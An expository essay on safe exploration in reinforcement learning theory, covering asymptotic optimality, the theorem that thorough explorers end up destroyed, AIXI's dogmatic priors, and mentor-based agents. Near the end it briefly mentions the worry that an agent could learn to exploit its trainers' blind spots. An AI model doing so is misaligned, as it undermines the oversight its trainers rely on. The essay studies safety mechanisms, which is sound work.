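*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls Hutter's pair of worlds, in which the first action determines all later rewards, the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Heaven gives a reward of 1 forever, and Hell gives 0 forever. An agent that picks one of the two actions with probability p has an expected value of p in one world and 1 − p in the other, so its expected value is at most 0.5 in at least one of them, whatever its learning algorithm.

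The problem remains even if the agent has a safe third option. Suppose an agent can stay in a room where it gets a reward of 0.5 per step, or go through a door that locks behind it. The reward behind the door is always 1 per step in one world and always 0 in the other. Compared with an agent that knows which world it is in, an agent that goes through with probability p loses an average of 0.5(1 − p) per step in the first world and 0.5p in the second. These losses add up to 0.5, so the agent loses at least 0.25 per step in at least one world.

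Plaut and colleagues describe three ways researchers get round this: they give the agent enough knowledge in advance, let it ask for help, or assume that it can recover from every error. The last assumption is the most common, and it can be easy to overlook, because a researcher can make it by comparing the agent only with what is still achievable after its mistakes, rather than by assuming that the world contains no traps.

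### Optimal from inside the trap

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two standards of this kind. An agent with policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment μ of a class, its value approaches the best possible value with probability 1:

$$V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\;\to\;0$$

V\* is the value of the best policy for μ, and both values are calculated from the agent's own history up to step t. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average of this gap over all steps so far goes to zero. If one button gives a reward two times in three and another one time in three, a strongly optimal agent must become ever less likely to press the worse button. A weakly optimal agent may keep pressing it at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, because those steps make up a share of all steps so far that shrinks to zero.

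An agent locked in the dark room therefore counts as optimal, like the agent that turned itself into a simpleton, because even the best policy could do no better from there. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and consider it unavoidable for learning in worlds with traps. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* adds that an agent could meet the weak standard by seeking out traps, since the best policy inside a trap is often simple.

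The standard does not count past mistakes against an agent, but it requires so much exploration that, as Lattimore and Hutter proved, no deterministic agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. In their proof, the action "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop choosing "down" many times in a row, because each such run would bring its value well below 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.99, a run of 29 is long enough for the argument.

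A second world is identical until the agent has given up such runs. From then on, 29 downs in a row unlock a reward of 1 for every further down. The agent fails in this world because it never makes the run, so it gets at most 0.5, while a better policy would get at least 0.75.

Random exploration can solve this problem. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t explores less and less but never stops for good, because the sum of 1/t over all steps is infinite. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, used this idea to build Inq, the first agent known to meet the strong standard in all computable environments, provided its planning horizon stays bounded. Exploring at random at a falling rate is not enough alone, since it may miss events that occur more and more rarely. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn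 more about which environment it is in.

Two other agents meet the weak standard. BayesExp explores in bursts whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, and the threshold falls over time. A Thompson sampler repeatedly draws one hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true.

### Why such an agent tries everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that this much exploration is dangerous. Researchers already knew that agents built to match the best policy from the start, on the assumption that there are no traps, will walk into traps if there are any. Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement, but the theorem shows that it is dangerous too.

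The theorem needs one assumption, which Cohen and colleagues call No Heaven. It says that the true world isn't one where the agent's value keeps coming arbitrarily close to 1, the maximum. The agent may still receive a reward of 1 infinitely often, as long as it doesn't receive nearly maximal rewards for nearly all of the period it cares about. An agent in such a heaven could safely stop exploring, because no untried action could be much better.

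Under this assumption, the "Try Everything" lemma holds for any strongly asymptotically optimal agent. If a program can recognise a situation that comes up infinitely often, then for any computable plan and any number of steps, the agent will, with probability 1, carry out the plan for that many steps from that situation infinitely many times.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an agent passes a rope infinitely often but only ever pulls it nine times. A second world is identical to the true one until the tenth pull, which brings a reward of 1 forever. A program can compute this world, since it only has to simulate the true world and count the pulls. The agent never makes the tenth pull, so both worlds give it the same percepts, and it behaves the same way in both.

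In the second world, however, the agent misses a chance to reach heaven every time it visits the rope. The best possible value there is 1, but under the No Heaven assumption the agent's own value stays below 1 by some margin. The gap therefore doesn't shrink to zero, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal there. The same argument works for any other finite number of pulls, so an asymptotically optimal agent must pull the rope infinitely often.

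The argument extends to plans with more steps by induction. If the plan is to climb a ladder and then pull the rope, the argument above shows that the agent will climb the ladder infinitely often. If it completed the plan only nine times, it would stand one step short of a possible heaven infinitely often, which leads to the same contradiction.

The step from this lemma to destruction is short. Suppose that the agent keeps getting into a situation where some plan of fixed length has at least a probability ε of destroying it. It will carry out that plan again and again, and its chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most

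$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\;\to\;0$$

Therefore, with probability 1, either the agent is destroyed or destruction stops being accessible to it. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. They prove the same result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, except that the dangerous situation must come up at a positive fraction of all steps, not just infinitely often.

The theorem covers any event that the agent could bring about, not only its own destruction. For example, such an agent would set fire to the laboratory if it kept having the chance.

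*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* notes that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It takes them because its optimality guarantee has to hold even in worlds that it considers very improbable. A better self-model would not save it, because it isn't mistaken about what the actions will probably do.

### What counts as incapacitated

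Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave destruction undefined. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that percepts no longer depend on the agent's actions, and the theorem holds either way. They justify the word "incapacitated" by observing that almost any capable agent in the real world has the means to destroy itself. They note that staff in mental hospitals know even a pen gives a person this capacity. An agent that could not destroy itself by any plan would have lost a great deal of its capability. They make an exception for programs such as a chess player, which never had the means to destroy themselves.

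The formal condition covers more than injury, however. Destruction is accessible only if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which one fixed plan, of fixed length, would destroy the agent with at least some fixed probability. Destruction may therefore be inaccessible because the agent's arms are broken, or because its engineers have removed every hazard from its surroundings.

An agent might even meet the definition of incapacitated by becoming more capable. Suppose it copies itself onto more and more machines, counts as alive while any copy runs, and can't reach all the copies with a single command. Destroying it then takes longer and longer plans, so a plan of any fixed length eventually stops being enough. By the definition, this agent is incapacitated, although it has lost nothing it would want to keep. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that every thorough explorer ends up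 destroyed or worse off. That conclusion also requires that the agent continues to have ways to die, which is a reasonable assumption about a single robot among cliffs and anvils.

### How long destruction may take

The theorem covers an infinite lifetime and gives no time for the agent's destruction. Suppose an agent pulls a rope with probability 1/t at step t, and each pull has a 1 per cent chance of destroying it. In its first million steps it pulls the rope about 14 times on average, and its chance of surviving them all is about 87 per cent. Its chance of survival stays above one half for more than 10²⁹ steps. If each pull were fatal half the time, only about one agent in 1,800 would survive the first million steps.

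Dangers that can be reached only through many exact steps could take even longer to find. Inq explores by following "expeditions", plans chosen for what they would teach it, and at every step it randomly decides again whether to continue. Its probability of following a given ten-step expedition is at most 1 in 1,100 at each step. If it followed the expedition only because of these random decisions, it would complete it less than once in 10³⁰ attempts.

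Cohen and colleagues tested approximations of Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling on a grid of 100 cells, where each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. All three explored until they fell into traps. This result depended on the traps being common and only a few moves away, whereas the theorem would apply however rare and remote the traps were.

The theorem also depends on requiring the agent to do well in every computable world. That includes the world in which a rope does nothing special nine times and brings heaven on the tenth pull. An agent that had to do well only in worlds with stable physical laws could ignore that possibility. It would still be uncertain about ropes it had never pulled, and the first pull of one could kill it.

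### How AIXI comes to stop exploring

The theorem does not apply to AIXI, because AIXI is not asymptotically optimal. Hutter had conjectured that it was weakly asymptotically optimal, but Laurent Orseau disproved this in *Optimality issues of universal greedy agents with static priors* (2010) by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate why with a simple example. Action 0 always pays 0.5. Action 1 pays 0 until some unknown step i, and 1 at every step from then on. The agent gives probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that action 1 never starts paying, and shares out the other half so that step i has probability

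$$\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$$

The probability that action 1 gives reward from step 0 is therefore 1/4. The discount factor is 0.9, so the first step carries a tenth of the total weight.

If the agent never tries action 1, its value is 0.5. If it tries action 1 once at the start, then with probability 0.25 it receives 1 forever, and with probability 0.75 it loses one step's reward and goes back to action 0. Trying action 1 is therefore worth 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, so the agent should explore.

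Now suppose that the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets 0. This rules out every hypothesis on which the action would have started paying by then, and raises the probability that it never will to 102/103, or about 0.99. Another test is now worth at most

$$\frac{102}{103}\times 0.45+\frac{1}{103}\approx 0.455$$

which is less than 0.5. The agent does better by taking action 0 forever, even though it will never find out if action 1 starts paying at step 5,000. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to keep checking.

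Orseau's result shows that this can happen with any fixed prior over all computable environments. In Leike's version of the proof, a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 and an exploratory action starts a pause with no reward. A pause that starts at step t covers all but 1/t of the discounted future, so later pauses are longer. With a discount factor of 0.99, a pause starting at step 100 would last 459 steps, and one starting at step 10,000 would last 917.

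If AIXI explored infinitely often in this world, its true value at the times it was about to explore would approach zero. AIXI's estimate of its own value converges to the true value, so the estimate would approach zero at those times too. But AIXI always assigns at least a fixed probability w to the true world, where the safe action is worth 0.5, so its estimate cannot fall below w/2. AIXI must therefore eventually stop exploring. In another world that is identical up to that point, but where exploring afterwards would bring a value of 1, AIXI stays at 0.5 forever.

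Orseau calls this the "good enough effect", according to Leike. The agent decides that its current strategy is good enough and that further exploration isn't worthwhile, much as the survival agent left its hatch shut. The journal version of Orseau's paper, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), concludes that this behaviour, although suboptimal in a sense, is "still the most rational one". Cohen and colleagues also consider it reasonable, given their theorem. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal and could never find out.

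### When a gamble on heaven is worth taking

In the example with two actions, the agent loses only one step's reward when a test fails. If a failed test instead reduced the reward to 0 forever, the value of the first test would drop from 0.5875 to 0.25, and the agent would never run that test.

The earlier calculation for the anvil gives the general rule: a Bayes-optimal agent whose present course has a value of V takes a gamble between 1 forever, with probability p, and 0 forever only if p > V. Many real gambles would also have a middle outcome, in which nothing much happens. If q is the probability of 0 forever, and the middle outcome costs next to nothing, the agent gains 1 − V with probability p and loses V with probability q. It takes the gamble only if

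$$\frac{p}{q}>\frac{V}{1-V}$$

An agent whose present value is 0.5 will gamble only if heaven is more likely than hell. At 0.9, heaven has to be more than nine times as likely as hell. At 0.1, the agent will gamble even if hell is eight times as likely as heaven. AIXI is therefore more willing to gamble when its present value is lower.

### Would AIXI drop the anvil to see what happens?

Yudkowsky's prediction that AIXI would drop the anvil "just to see what happens" describes an asymptotically optimal agent better than it describes AIXI. If an anvil is always within reach, and dropping it has some fixed chance of destroying the agent, an asymptotically optimal agent in a world without heaven will drop it with probability 1.

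A Thompson sampler does almost exactly what Yudkowsky described. If it gives a probability of one in a million to the hypothesis that the anvil brings riches, and draws a new hypothesis every 459 steps, it will take about 459 million steps, on average, to draw that one and act on it. The hypothesis won't become less probable in the meantime, as long as the competing hypotheses make the same predictions about everything except the anvil.

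AIXI never acts on a hypothesis in this way. It weighs the one-in-a-million chance of riches against the chance of ruin. Even a dualistic agent can predict ruin, as Orseau confirmed in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. If AIXI is earning 0.5 per step and considers ruin more likely than riches, it leaves the anvil alone, however long it lives.

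Whether AIXI considers ruin more likely depends on its evidence and its prior. An AIXI that expects to recover from any damage would still expect to lose little from the experiment. The theorems about exploration don't rule out such an AIXI, but they show that AIXI has no general tendency to try everything.

### A prior that fears everything else

The prior can matter much more than the evidence. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow almost any fixed policy for fear of hell. Given a computable policy π and an ordinary universal mixture ξ, they define a dogmatic world that behaves exactly as ξ predicts as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent deviates, it enters hell, where its reward is 0 forever.

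The dogmatic prior gives this world a probability of 1/(1 + ε) and leaves ε/(1 + ε) for ξ. The result is still a universal mixture, because every computable environment keeps some weight. While the agent follows π, the dogmatic world and ξ predict the same percepts, so no evidence ever changes the balance between them. Deviating brings nothing in the dogmatic world and at most 1 under ξ, so it is worth at most

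$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}<\varepsilon$$

AIXI therefore keeps following π as long as it expects π to be worth more than ε. With ε = 0.01, an agent that expects a reward of 0.02 per step will not try anything else, even if another action would give a reward of 1. If π guesses the bits of a sequence and gets only one in three right, AIXI will do worse than an agent that guesses by tossing a coin.

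A dogmatic prior can make AIXI either avoid anvils or drop one on its own head. If π stays ten metres away from every anvil, AIXI will too. AIXI can also be made to follow a π that drops an anvil on the agent's head at step 1,000, because the ordinary mixture always gives some weight to worlds in which the anvil does no harm. Dropping it therefore has some small positive value, and ε can be set below that value. AIXI would then drop the anvil because it believes that any other action would bring zero reward forever, and curiosity about the result would play no part.

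If the agent's lifetime is finite, an "indifference prior" can also make every policy optimal. Its reference machine scrambles each of the agent's actions with a random bit before the environment receives it, so AIXI expects the same percepts whatever it does. Whether this AIXI drops the anvil depends only on how it breaks ties.

Leike and Hutter regard the machines behind these priors as unnatural, but it is hard to find a principle that excludes them. One could require that the reference machine and an ordinary one can each simulate the other with a short program. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run programs written for the ordinary one. The length of the program needed for the other direction depends mainly on the length of π, so the requirement would exclude elaborate dogmas but not "do nothing". The choice of the ordinary machine would also still need to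 be justified.

Dogmatic fear has limits. The threat of hell can't deter an agent that cares only about its next reward. Ergodic Markov decision processes contain no hell, and in them a Bayes-optimal agent whose horizon grows without limit becomes strongly asymptotically optimal whatever its prior. There is no such guarantee for AIXI's own class of environments.

Meulemans and colleagues mention the usual remedy of adding exploration, such as Thompson sampling. This frees the agent from a bad prior by making it try what the prior forbids, but it also exposes the agent to dangers that a good prior would have kept it away from. The designer can't prevent that exposure without knowing which of the forbidden actions are dangerous. Cohen and colleagues respond to this danger by giving up asymptotic optimality and proposing Mentee, an agent that leaves its exploration to a mentor.

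## Can a mentor make learning safe when some mistakes are final?

A mentor is a person or system that the agent can ask to choose an action for it or show what the mentor would do. If the mentor knows which actions are fatal, the agent can learn from the mentor's choices without trying those actions itself. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) recommends giving any high-stakes AI system a designated supervisor to ask.

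Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a practical reason for using a mentor. For any task that people can do, somebody already has the prior knowledge needed to avoid traps, but much of it is intuitive and hard to write down formally. Letting the agent ask that person may be easier than formalizing what they know.

An agent that always asked its mentor what to do would be exactly as safe as the mentor, but it would never do better and would take up all the mentor's time. The difficult part is deciding when the agent should ask and what it may do on its own.

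### Asking when there is something to learn

Mentee, the agent that Cohen and colleagues proposed, has beliefs about which environment it is in and which policy its mentor follows. When it acts on its own, it chooses the action with the highest expected reward, much as AIXI does. At each step, it hands control to the mentor with probability

$$\beta(h)=\sum_{m\ge 1}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Big\{1,\;\frac{\eta}{m}\,V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}(h)\Big\}$$

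Here V^IG is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps under the mentor's control, measured by how much its beliefs would change. The designer sets the constant η, and the fractions in front add up to 1. Because the formula includes Mentee's past estimates of what it would learn, a long lesson that seemed worthwhile at the start still raises the chance that Mentee defers to the mentor halfway through.

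Suppose Mentee considers two hypotheses about what lies across a bridge equally likely. If it expects the mentor to cross and reveal which is true, it expects to gain one bit of information. If it were already 99 per cent sure of one hypothesis, it would expect to gain only 0.08 bits, so it would be much less likely to ask the mentor.

Cohen and colleagues prove that if Mentee's planning horizon stays bounded, its probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero, and its value eventually matches or exceeds that of the mentor's policy. The first result holds because Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, which limits how much information it can gain. If it kept deferring with more than some fixed probability, it would eventually exceed that limit. The second holds because Mentee's predictions about the mentor's policy become accurate, so it would switch to that policy if it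 were clearly better than its own.

But the second guarantee, like asymptotic optimality, covers only how well Mentee does from the situation it is in at the time, so it still holds if Mentee walks into a trap while acting on its own. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe. It may still generalise badly and destroy itself while pursuing reward.

This could happen, for example, because Mentee's beliefs about the mentor and about the environment are independent by definition. If the mentor always walks round a frozen pond, Mentee learns to predict the detour but doesn't count it as evidence that the ice is thin. Suppose Mentee earns a reward of 0.5 per step, and gives probability 0.6 to the hypothesis that crossing brings a reward of 1 forever and 0.4 to the hypothesis that it brings 0 forever. Mentee will cross as soon as it is acting on its own, because the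 expected reward from crossing is 0.6 per step. Asking the mentor wouldn't reveal what happens on the ice, because the mentor never crosses.

Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation of Mentee in the grid where Inq, BayesExp and the Thompson sampler fell into traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward on average than the three exploring agents and its mentor. It deferred to the mentor in 6.7% of its steps, plus or minus 2.5 percentage points.

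Mentee therefore learned where the rewards were from a mentor who wasn't looking for them. But the experiment was an easy test of Mentee's weak point, because Mentee's prior gave each unknown cell a 1 in 4 chance of being a trap. With a trap meaning a loss of 30 per step forever, Mentee had good reason to stay off any cell the mentor had not visited. A grid with traps that had a low probability under Mentee's prior would have been a harder test.

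### An advisor whose choices are evidence

Kosoy's agent learns about danger from the choices of its mentor, whom Kosoy calls an advisor. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes both how the world responds to actions and how the advisor behaves in that world. The advisor must be "sane", meaning that it never takes an action that lowers the best long-run reward still attainable, and that in every state it takes a best action with at least some small probability ε.

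This is enough to solve the Heaven or Hell problem in one step. A sane advisor takes whichever action leads to Heaven. The agent doesn't know which world it is in, so it delegates. If the advisor takes action 0, the agent can rule out the world where action 0 is ruinous.

In general, the agent draws one hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed interval. Before each action, it checks whether a sane advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the agent acts. If not, it lets the advisor act and updates its beliefs based on the advisor's choice. The agent also discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold, since otherwise a very unlikely hypothesis could keep it delegating forever. In doing so, it accepts the risk that it might discard the true hypothesis.

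Kosoy proves a bound on the agent's regret, which is the reward it loses compared with the best policy for the true world. If the agent's planning horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on its average regret falls to a tenth, while the number of delegations grows only about tenfold. Because regret is measured against the best policy, the agent can end up performing far better than its advisor. An advisor that takes the best action one time in a hundred is good enough, as long as it never enters a trap.

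The method assumes a very restricted world. The agent needs a finite list of hypotheses with finitely many states and actions, and the list must include the true world and the advisor's true behaviour. The designer also has to retune the agent for each discount factor.

### Treating the unprecedented as fatal

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, keep Mentee's general environments and make the agent more careful when it acts on its own. Their agent ranks its hypotheses by probability and takes them from the top until together they cover more than a fraction β of its belief. It then chooses the policy whose worst result among those hypotheses is best:

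$$\pi^{\beta}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^{\beta}}V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)$$

In the earlier choice between a room that pays 0.5 per step and a door that locks, suppose the agent assigns probability 0.9 to the door leading to a reward of 1 per step forever and 0.1 to it leading to 0 forever. A Bayes-optimal agent goes through, because the expected reward of 0.9 per step is more than 0.5. An agent with β = 0.95 considers both hypotheses and values the door at 0, the worse of the two outcomes, so it stays. With β = 0.85, it considers only the favourable hypothesis and goes through.

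To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor. It defers if, under those hypotheses, the mentor would earn more than the agent's own worst-case value plus a random margin. It also defers whenever every policy has a worst-case value of 0. In the example with β = 0.95, the agent defers about 11 per cent of the time if it thinks the mentor is as likely to go through the door as to stay and the margin is uniform between 0 and 2.

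As with Mentee, the agent's value eventually reaches at least the mentor's from the same position, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. Cohen and Hutter also prove a safety theorem that covers the agent's whole lifetime. It applies to any event that has never happened and that a program can recognise within the limits that define the agent's hypothesis class. If β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause the event. The designers don't need to know how to describe the event.

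The proof uses a hypothesis that matches the true world until the event happens, and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. Before the event, this hypothesis and the true one predict the same percepts, so no evidence can favour one over the other. If β is high enough, this hypothesis is always among those the agent considers. The worst-case value of causing the event is then 0, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor.

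Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior uses the threat of the same kind of hell, where rewards stay at zero forever, to make AIXI follow one arbitrary policy. For every sufficiently simple event that has never happened before, the pessimistic agent considers the hypothesis that the event leads to such a hell. If the mentor causes the event and rewards continue, the agent can rule out that hypothesis. This inference assumes that the rewards the agent actually receives never fall to zero.

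This would keep an agent from dropping an anvil on its processor, even if it had never learned what an anvil does. The chance that the theorem fails for a given event is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the prior weight of the event's fatal version. If w is one in 100,000 and the designers want a failure chance below 1 per cent, 1 − β must be below one in ten million. The agent would then have to consider very improbable worlds in every decision. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, so that the true world and its fatal versions gain weight before the agent takes over.

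Such an agent can still outperform its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 0.5, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however high β is. But the theorem rules out harmless or beneficial unprecedented events as firmly as fatal ones, and nobody can compute the agent except for very simple classes of hypotheses. The performance results also hold only in the limit and don't bound how much reward the agent loses along the way.

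### One run, with no way back

For a run of finite length T, Plaut and colleagues prove a bound that includes all the agent's losses from irreversible mistakes. Their agent moves through a world with infinitely many states, some of which may be impossible to leave, and nobody returns it to the start. The next state depends only on the current state and action. At each step, the agent sees its state and may ask the mentor, who shows the action they would take there. The agent starts with no data and never sees a reward.

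They define regret by comparing two separate runs from the same starting point, one by the mentor and one by the agent:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(s^m_t,\pi^m(s^m_t)\big)-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here s^m are the states the mentor visits under policy π^m, and s and a are the agent's states and actions. If the mentor chooses Heaven and the agent chooses Hell, the agent loses 1 at every step after the first, so its regret is T − 1. This agent would count as a success under the standard that Mentee meets.

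Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the number of questions to grow more slowly than T, the number of steps in the run, so that each shrinks towards zero as a share of T. If both grew as T to the power 3/4, for example, each would be 1,000 in a run of 10,000 steps (10 per cent) and a million in a run of 100 million (1 per cent).

Since the agent will almost never see the same state twice, it has to transfer what the mentor showed it in one state to others like it. The assumption that makes this possible is local generalisation. Let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe by taking action a in state s. Then, for some constant L and any two states s and s′,

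$$\big|\mu(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\big|\;\le\;L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

The left side is how much it matters in s if the agent copies what the mentor did in s′ instead of doing what the mentor would do in s. The more alike the two states are, the smaller that difference must be. In Plaut and colleagues' example, a 3.1-millimetre spot on an X-ray probably carries about the same risk of cancer as an otherwise similar 3-millimetre spot. Without this assumption, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even when the mentor follows a simple rule.

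### From harmless mistakes to fatal ones

The proof starts with a guarantee for a setting where mistakes do no lasting harm. Three reductions then extend it to the setting where some mistakes are final, each turning a guarantee for an easier problem into one for a harder problem.

In the easiest problem, a learner predicts the mentor's action at each of T steps and finds out after each prediction whether it was right. If the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity, standard methods make a number of mistakes that grows only logarithmically with T. The first reduction lets the learner ask the mentor at random on about k of the T steps, instead of needing an answer at every step, and learn only from those answers. This multiplies the bound on its mistakes by at most T/k.

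The second reduction addresses the problem that *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* studied, where some mistakes are irreparable and the agent's only task is to avoid them. The agent keeps the learner from the first reduction but adds a memory and a safety check. When the learner proposes an action, the agent searches its memory for the most similar state in which the mentor took that action. If that state is more than a threshold ε away from the current one, the agent asks the mentor, does what the mentor says and stores the answer. Otherwise it follows the learner.

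Suppose a robot has to cross frozen ponds or go round them. Its state is the thickness of the ice, the threshold is 2 centimetres, and the mentor crosses only if the ice is at least 19 centimetres thick.

| Ice | Learner's proposal | Nearest stored case with that action | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | Cross | None | Asks; the mentor crosses |
| 21 cm | Cross | 20 cm, 1 cm away | Crosses |
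| 12 cm | Cross | 20 cm, 8 cm away | Asks; the mentor goes round |
| 13 cm | Go round | 12 cm, 1 cm away | Goes round |
| 13 cm | Cross | 20 cm, 7 cm away | Asks; the mentor goes round |
| 18.5 cm | Cross | 20 cm, 1.5 cm away | Crosses |

The fifth row shows why the robot checks the action as well as the state. It has already encountered ice of 13 centimetres, but it has never seen the mentor cross anything like it. In the last row, the robot makes a mistake, because the mentor would have gone round. If L is 0.01 per centimetre, local generalisation means that this mistake adds at most 1.5 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, and no mistake that passes the check can add more than 2. The robot also asks the mentor at random now and then, so that the learner can improve.

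The agent's total extra chance of catastrophe is therefore at most the number of mistakes times Lε. The agent can't just use a tiny ε, because a smaller threshold makes it ask more questions. Plaut and colleagues choose ε and k according to the length of the run, so that the total extra chance goes to zero as runs get longer.

The third reduction uses the safety bound to limit lost reward, without changing the algorithm. Plaut and colleagues consider what the mentor would do in the states the agent visits. This lets them split the regret into the loss from being in worse states than the mentor and the loss from taking worse actions than the mentor would in the same states. The agent drifts away from the states the mentor would have reached only when it acts differently, and each such mistake changes the probabilities of the next state by at most Lε. By any given step, the accumulated drift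 is no greater than the bound on the extra chance of catastrophe. Even if every drift ended in a trap, the agent would lose at most 1 unit of reward per step, so the loss from worse states is at most T times that bound.

Suppose, for example, that the state is a number between 0 and 1, L is 1, and the run lasts 100 million steps. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the agent asks the mentor at random about a million times and makes about 100 mistakes. With ε = 0.0001, these mistakes add about 0.01 to its chance of catastrophe. It may therefore lose up to a million in reward, or 1 per cent of the maximum. The safety checks add only about 10,000 questions, because stored cases 0.0001 apart cover the whole range.

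### What more dimensions cost

For a state described by n numbers, the final bound on regret is proportional to

$$L\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\Big(d\log T+\frac{1}{\sigma}\Big)$$

where d measures the complexity of the class of policies that the mentor's belongs to, and σ measures how far chance spreads out the states the agent meets. The number of questions grows with the same power of T. Plaut and colleagues know of no earlier result that guarantees both high reward and growing independence in an infinite world where mistakes can be permanent.

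The power gets closer to 1 as n increases, because the agent has to cover the space of states with stored cases. If cases are 0.1 apart, it takes about 10 to cover a line of length 1, about 100 to cover a square with sides of that length, and about 10 billion to cover a ten-dimensional cube. The table shows T to this power as a share of the run, again without constants and logarithms.

| Numbers describing the state | Power of T | Share after a million steps | Steps until the share falls to 10% |
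|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 3% | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 0.83 | 10% | 10⁶ |
| 5 | 0.92 | 32% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 0.95 | 53% | 10²² |

The guarantee would be almost useless within any realistic lifetime for a robot with a camera, because each image consists of thousands of numbers. Plaut and colleagues accept that their bounds are weak in high dimensions and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect that starting the agent with a set of recorded examples would help a lot, since it would no longer have to cover the whole input space by asking the mentor.

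### What the mentor has to be

In all these results, the agent's safety depends on the mentor. Plaut and colleagues don't assume that the mentor is safe, but they guarantee only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor. If the mentor wrecks one robot in ten, the agent may too. A careless mentor would do more harm to Kosoy's agent, which treats any action the mentor might take in a state as safe there. If the mentor crossed thin ice once and was lucky, the agent could keep crossing it on its own.

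The mentor has to know what is dangerous for the agent, which may differ from what is dangerous for the mentor. For example, a person can walk through a shallow stream that would short-circuit a robot. But the mentor doesn't have to recognise every danger. Cohen and colleagues point out that a mentor may avoid a long, unfamiliar sequence of fatal actions because it would never occur to them, even if they wouldn't see the danger while watching someone else begin it. This is a reason to have the mentor act rather than watch and intervene. It also partly answers Rob B's worry that an agent will learn to exploit its trainers' blind spots, at least for the pessimistic agent, which avoids whatever nobody has done before.

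The mentor must also be available throughout the run, because the agent can't put off a question until later. The share of steps on which the agent asks goes to zero, but in Plaut and colleagues' bound the total number of questions keeps growing with the length of the run. A surgeon supervising a robot can take over during an operation, but a backup driver may have less than a second to do so.

How much an agent can gain from asking a mentor depends on the benchmark. Plaut and colleagues' agent is only guaranteed to come close to its mentor's performance, so it isn't guaranteed to succeed at tasks that no mentor can do well. Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible policy, but only in a small world. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that their agent would often beat a human. They suggest, hesitantly, that people "very often" fail to notice patterns that are 99 per cent likely to be real,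 given what those people have seen.

Plaut and colleagues' method also depends on measuring similarity. The agent needs to know exactly how far the present state is from the stored ones, though it doesn't need to know L or have an explicit description of the state in which similar situations are close together. This amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. An anvil hanging from a sound rope and an anvil hanging from a frayed one may differ by a few pixels. If the measure of distance treats them as nearly the same, the agent will walk under the second because the mentor walked under the first. A measure that separates them already contains some of the knowledge about danger that the agent was supposed to get from the mentor.

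### Learning without knowing what one is

None of these agents needs a self-model. Mentee and the pessimistic agent have beliefs about the mentor's policy but none about their own, and they plan their future actions as AIXI does. Kosoy's agent needs to know only which actions a sane advisor might take. Plaut and colleagues' agent doesn't predict the consequences of its actions at all. It can avoid being crushed by an anvil without representing the anvil, its processor or its own destruction, because the mentor knew about them when the agent asked for help.

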